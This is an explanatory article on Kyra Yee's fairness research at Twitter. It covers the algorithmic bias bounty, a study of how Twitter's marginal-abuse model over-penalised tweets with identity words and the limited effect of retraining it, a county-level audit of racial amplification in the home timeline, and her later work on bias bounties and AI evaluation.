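The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the scoring but objected to awarding points for the number of people affected. Sasha Costanza-Chock, its director of research and design, told Tech Brew that the worst harms often fall on small groups. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, said that the rule would discourage entrants from studying bias against trans people. The organisers ran into a related problem during judging, when META staff argued for entries that were not going to win. They added "honorable mentions" for important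 findings that had scored too low for a prize. These came after the contest had closed, so they could not have changed what entrants chose to study.

### The lessons she published

In September 2021 Yee and Irene Font Peradejordi, a user researcher on the team, published *Sharing Learnings From the First Algorithmic Bias Bounty Challenge* on Twitter's engineering blog. They wrote that the contest had revealed a wide range of problems in a short time and confirmed that Twitter could not find every problem on its own. They noted that discussions of bias usually focus on race and gender, while the entries also covered age, disability, religion, military veterans and languages. They were particularly pleased to receive several entries about the Global South, because fairness research had concentrated on Western and US concerns.

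Based on the results, they also suggested that the model had often learned its biases from the eye-tracking data, which the audit had not examined. Since that data was public, they warned that other companies' products could have the same problems. The winning entries fit this explanation but do not prove it, because they tested the finished model and not its training data.

The contest had little direct effect on Twitter's product. The company had already stopped using the algorithm for most photographs on its phone apps, and a spokesperson told ZDNet that the aim "was not to identify additional changes we need to make to our product". Kenway, François and colleagues from the Algorithmic Justice League warned in a January 2022 report, *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, that bounties achieve little unless a company can assess reports and act on them. They also noted that companies running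 bounties can usually keep the findings secret.

Chowdhury wanted to make the contest a permanent programme, and another Twitter job advertisement, for a *META AI Risk and Security Lead*, listed building one among the duties. Other organisations took up the idea. Bias Buccaneers ran a bounty with support from companies including Twitter and Microsoft, and hoped to hold at least two more in 2023, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. Humane Intelligence later announced a series of ten bounties, starting with a $10,000 contest to predict which prompts would lead a language model to give biased or misleading answers.

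## What else did she study at Twitter, and what is known of her work since?

After the cropping audit, Yee led a study of the software that kept borderline abusive tweets out of Twitter's recommendations. The study found that the software wrongly penalised tweets containing words linked to marginalised groups, and that a simple correction helped only a little. She also co-wrote two papers on whose posts get seen. Since Twitter laid off most of the META team in November 2022, she has published papers on bias bounties and AI evaluation.

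### What a high score did to a tweet

Twitter deleted tweets that broke its rules on abuse and hateful conduct. It left up tweets that came close to breaking them, which it called "marginal abuse", but tried not to spread them. A model of about 100 million parameters scored every English tweet from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning the tweet was more likely to be marginal abuse.

In *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), Yee and five colleagues describe three uses of this score. Twitter would not recommend a tweet to people who did not follow its author if the score passed a set threshold. It also used the score to help decide how to order replies and when to ask people to reconsider a tweet before posting it. The score never led to deletion, but an author whose tweet wrongly scored high could lose readers and, over time, followers.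 Yee's co-authors were Alice Schoenauer Sebag, Olivia Redfield, Matthias Eck, Emily Sheng and Luca Belli.

Five reviewers read each tweet used to train the model, and the majority decided whether it fitted any of nine descriptions, such as sexual harassment, dehumanisation or malicious use of slurs. Earlier research had found that such models raise more false alarms about marginalised groups. Words like "gay" and "Muslim" often appear in abuse, so a model can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of it.

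Reclaimed slurs, insults that the people they target have adopted for themselves, are especially easy to misjudge. Some are used as neutral labels and others in defiance, as in the name "slut walk" for a protest march. Counterspeech, which answers or condemns abuse, is also easy to misjudge because it shares much of the same vocabulary. Twitter's model received only the text of a single tweet as input, so it could not account for who was speaking or what they were replying to.

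How Twitter collected its examples added to the problem. Some came from a random sample weighted by how often people had seen each tweet, and only 2 per cent of these were abusive. To find more abuse, Twitter also picked tweets that the existing model scored highly or that users seemed likely to report, and 30 per cent of those were abusive. This second sample gave the model too few harmless uses of words that also occur in abuse. It also let one version's mistakes affect the next version's training data.

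### Starting from the mistakes

Yee and her co-authors started from the tweets the model got wrong and looked for words those tweets had in common. A bias audit usually begins with a list of groups to compare. The cropping audit had taken people's race and gender from Wikidata, but Twitter held no such labels for most of its users, and guessing them would have raised privacy and stereotyping problems. Auditors can instead list sensitive words, but they may overlook words that matter in communities they don't know.

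The word "queer", once only a slur and now also an ordinary label, shows how this worked. The tweet in the example is invented.

1. The researchers took English tweets that reviewers had labelled between April and August 2021, and compared the labels with the model's scores. If the model scored "Queer film night at the library on Friday" above the threshold and the reviewers had called it harmless, it counted as a false positive.
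2. They turned each tweet into a list of numbers, one for each word, by a method called tf-idf. In its basic form, the number is the count of the word in the tweet multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of tweets and n is the number that contain the word. Rarer words therefore count for more. The researchers left out very common and very rare words, which left 6,313.
3. They trained a second, much simpler model to predict from these numbers whether a tweet was a false positive. It gave every word a weight, and a high weight meant that the word's presence made a false positive more likely.
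4. They ranked the words by weight and examined the top 350. "Queer" was one of them.

The researchers then sorted many of the 350 words into themes by hand. Besides identity words such as "gay", "Black", "Jewish" and "deaf", they found reclaimed slurs, possible counterspeech ("racist", "privileged"), countries, politicians, party labels and sexual terms. Some swear words were on the list because people use them without insulting anyone. The paper's example, "I saw his ass at the store yesterday", follows a pattern in African American English in which "his ass" means "him".

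This method involves less guesswork than drawing up a list in advance, but the researchers still had to decide what the words had in common and which ones to correct. They left political and sexual terms for later work, although political words made up a large part of the list. A high rank also does not prove that Twitter's model treated a word unfairly. The simple model compared false positives with all other tweets, including those that Twitter's model had rightly flagged, so a word could rank highly just because it often appears in heated arguments.

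### How much the correction helped

To measure the problem more directly, Yee and colleagues chose 33 words and tested whether Twitter's model could separate harmless tweets containing each word from abusive tweets without it. For "queer", the measure is

P(score of an abusive tweet without "queer" > score of a harmless tweet with "queer")

with both tweets drawn at random. A value of 1 means that the model always ranks the abusive tweet higher. Suppose three abusive tweets without the word score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two harmless tweets with it score 0.6 and 0.2. The abusive tweet scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the measure is 5/6, or about 0.83. If retraining lowered the 0.6 to 0.4, it would rise to 1.

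To correct the model, the researchers added more ordinary uses of the 33 words to its training data. For example, if the data held 1,000 harmless tweets containing the word "queer", they would add 500 random tweets containing it. Across all the words, they added about 46,000 tweets to a training set of some 515,000. The paper counts 7,987 of the added tweets as abusive and 36,039 as harmless, which makes 18 per cent abusive, though these two figures fall about 2,400 short of the total it gives.

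They tested the old and new versions on tweets from February to May 2022. The table gives the gap between the best and worst of the 33 words, and the spread across all of them, measured as a standard deviation adjusted for sample size. Lower is better for both, but higher is better in the last two rows, which cover tweets in general.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tweets with the word against abusive ones without it: gap | 0.317 | 0.264 |
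| The same: spread | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Abusive tweets with the word against harmless ones without it: gap | 0.110 | 0.098 |
| The same: spread | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Abusive against harmless tweets, both with the word: gap | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| The same: spread | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| All tweets: ranking abusive above harmless | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| All tweets: precision and recall | 0.657 | 0.645 |

The first two rows matter most for false alarms. The gap shrank by about a sixth, but the spread hardly changed, which suggests the improvement came mainly at the extremes. A gap can also shrink because the best word gets worse, and some words did get worse. Because all six fairness figures improved, Yee and colleagues concluded that the new version was better, but they described the gains as minimal. They gave no margins of error for these figures because the standard way of calculating such margins was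 unreliable here.

The drop in performance was also small. The score in the last row combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are abusive) with recall (the share of abusive tweets that the model flags). It fell by 0.012, less than the uncertainty of 0.017 that the paper reports for each version.

The researchers could not work out why the correction helped some words and not others. They grouped the words into eight themes and found that the gender theme improved while a group of insulting terms for women did not. They also checked the number of added tweets, the share that were abusive and the size of the test set, but found no significant link between any of these and the differences. Small samples made the results for rarer words uncertain. The test set held 7,094 tweets with "fuckin" but only 173 with "queer" and 79 with "privileged".

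It is hard to judge what the correction would change in practice, because the paper's measures cover every possible threshold, while Twitter used a particular one. The paper does not report the share of harmless tweets the model wrongly flagged at that threshold before or after the change.

More fundamentally, it is unclear whether the reviewers' labels were right. They had marked 671 of the 1,001 test tweets containing "racist" as abusive. One of the nine descriptions was a claim that someone is morally inferior, which could include accusing a person of racism, although Twitter did not limit a tweet's reach for that alone. If reviewers mistook counterspeech or reclaimed slurs for abuse, the study would have counted the model's matching mistakes as correct. Yee and colleagues proposed checking the labels, and called for regular audits, more control for users and consultation with the communities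 affected. They also warned that their method finds widespread problems more easily than serious ones affecting small groups. The Algorithmic Justice League had made a similar criticism of the bias bounty's scoring.

### Whose tweets people saw

Yee was also second author of *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline* (Belli, Yee and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether the timeline gave tweets from some racial groups a larger audience than others. Twitter did not collect its users' race, so the researchers compared US counties, for which the Census Bureau publishes racial breakdowns. They assigned each user to the county where they had logged in most often during two weeks of August 2021, then counted views of tweets from 1 to 9 September. The study covered tens of millions of users in 3,099 counties.

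People with more followers, or who tweet more, naturally get more views. To allow for this, the researchers calculated

normalised views = unique views / ((1 + tweets) × (1 + followers))

Someone with 99 followers who posted nine tweets and got 500 views would have a figure of 500 / (10 × 100), or 0.5. The researchers called a user "amplified" if this figure was above the US median. They tested whether a county's share of amplified users rose or fell with the Black or white share of its population.

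Counties where white people made up more of the population had a slightly smaller share of amplified users. When larger counties were given more weight, a white share 10 percentage points higher was associated with an amplified share about 1.5 points lower, and a Black share 10 points higher with an amplified share about 0.5 points higher. Belli and colleagues say the link with the Black share was not statistically significant, but their table gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.032 to 0.073 for the coefficient, which excludes zero and would normally make the result significant. The link was still very weak, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation between counties.

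A second test, which compared counties above and below the median for each group, does little to settle the matter. Its main measure shows how much two distributions differ, but not which half had more amplified users. The paper also lists a "mean" for each half, such as 30.38 and 31.60 for the Black population. These figures equal the number of counties in each half divided by 50, so they appear to be the average bar height in a chart, not a measure of visibility.

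Even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret, because urban and rural areas differ in both racial make-up and use of Twitter, and the researchers did not adjust for this. They also assumed that without bias every county would have the same share of amplified users, though some places may have more events that people want to read about.

County averages also cannot show which users were amplified. For example, if a county has 1,000 users, of whom 400 are Black and 550 are amplified, all 550 could be among the 600 who are not Black. Ruling that out would require knowing each user's race. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that having this information is the best way to detect bias, but that never collecting it is the best way to prevent its misuse. They released their county data so that others could extend the work.

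The second paper on visibility, *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022), concerned recommendation systems in general and lists Yee as fourth of five authors. One common remedy for software that always picks the highest score, a practice criticized in the cropping audit, is to add chance. *Random Isn't Always Fair* shows that this can make exposure less equal. Large systems first draw up a short list of candidates for each user and then rank it. In the paper's example, ten users each get a list of four creators and look only at the first. Ranking by relevance puts a different creator first for each user, so all ten creators get one view. But one of them, J, is on every list, usually in last place. If the system shuffles each list, J can expect 2.5 views, while six of the others can expect 0.75 each.

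This can happen in practice when a system fills out short lists with popular accounts. The proposed remedy still uses chance but gives better odds to items that appear on fewer lists.

### The rush to publish and the layoffs

All three papers came out in the autumn of 2022, as Elon Musk was taking over Twitter. The paper on randomness appeared in September, the abuse study in October, and the county audit in November, after Musk had completed the purchase. The team hurried to release its research because it feared losing the chance, according to Pete Syme's *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*, a Business Insider summary of a report in WIRED. One former employee said they expected that "the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed".

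Yee (2022) gave an invited talk on the abuse study, under the same title, at a workshop held by Queer in AI, a research community, during the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning. Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues (2023) formally published the paper in July 2023, at a workshop on trustworthy language processing in Toronto.

The layoffs began on the evening of 3 November 2022. The next day Kristian Lum, a META researcher and co-author of two of Yee's papers, wrote that the "entire META team minus one was let go", Gizmodo reported. Joan Deitchman, a senior engineering manager, said that the team was gone. Twitter also cut its whole human rights team. Gizmodo does not name Yee, and no direct confirmation has been found that Twitter laid her off. If she was still on the team, she was very likely laid off, given Lum's account.

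In WIRED's February 2023 report, Chowdhury said the team had been "rightfully worried" about the change of leadership, a passage that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes. Yee also spoke to the magazine and argued that companies should discuss their problems openly.

### Work since Twitter

Yee's next paper, *Bound by the Bounty* (Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues, 2023), criticised the kind of contest she had helped to run. It lists her affiliation as Queer in AI. She and her co-authors write that some of them had taken part in Twitter's 2021 bounty and were disappointed that its scoring missed common harms to queer people. In 2022 they held a workshop at a conference on fairness in computing, where nine teams of about three to five people discussed how to redesign such contests.

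The teams raised problems with the contests as well as with AI systems. One objection, which the Algorithmic Justice League had also made, was to scoring harms by the number of people affected. Dennler and colleagues conclude that bounties cannot work as audits unless the affected communities own them, and that communities also need a say in design and the power to refuse a system. This goes well beyond Yee's 2021 conclusion that the contest had shown the value of outside help. The workshop provides only limited evidence for requiring community ownership, since just two of the nine teams discussed ownership, incentives and responsibilities. All the participants were attending an academic conference, so their views may differ from those of other queer users.

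The latest record of her career is the May 2025 position paper, which lists her affiliation as Indeed but gives no job title. In it, Schwartz and colleagues argue that standard AI tests measure a system's immediate output but miss its longer-term effects on people, work and society. They propose adding field tests with ordinary users, attempts to provoke failures, and early consultation with people a system might harm. The byline does not show which parts Yee contributed.

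The same Kyra Yee almost certainly co-wrote these later papers. Her co-authors include Irene Font Peradejordi, with whom she had written up the bounty's lessons, on the 2023 paper and Chowdhury on the 2025 paper. The computer science database csauthors.net also lists both papers with her earlier work under the author record *Kyra Yee*. No later paper, talk or staff page has been found that shows whether she is still at Indeed, nor has any public statement by her on AI alignment or catastrophic risk.
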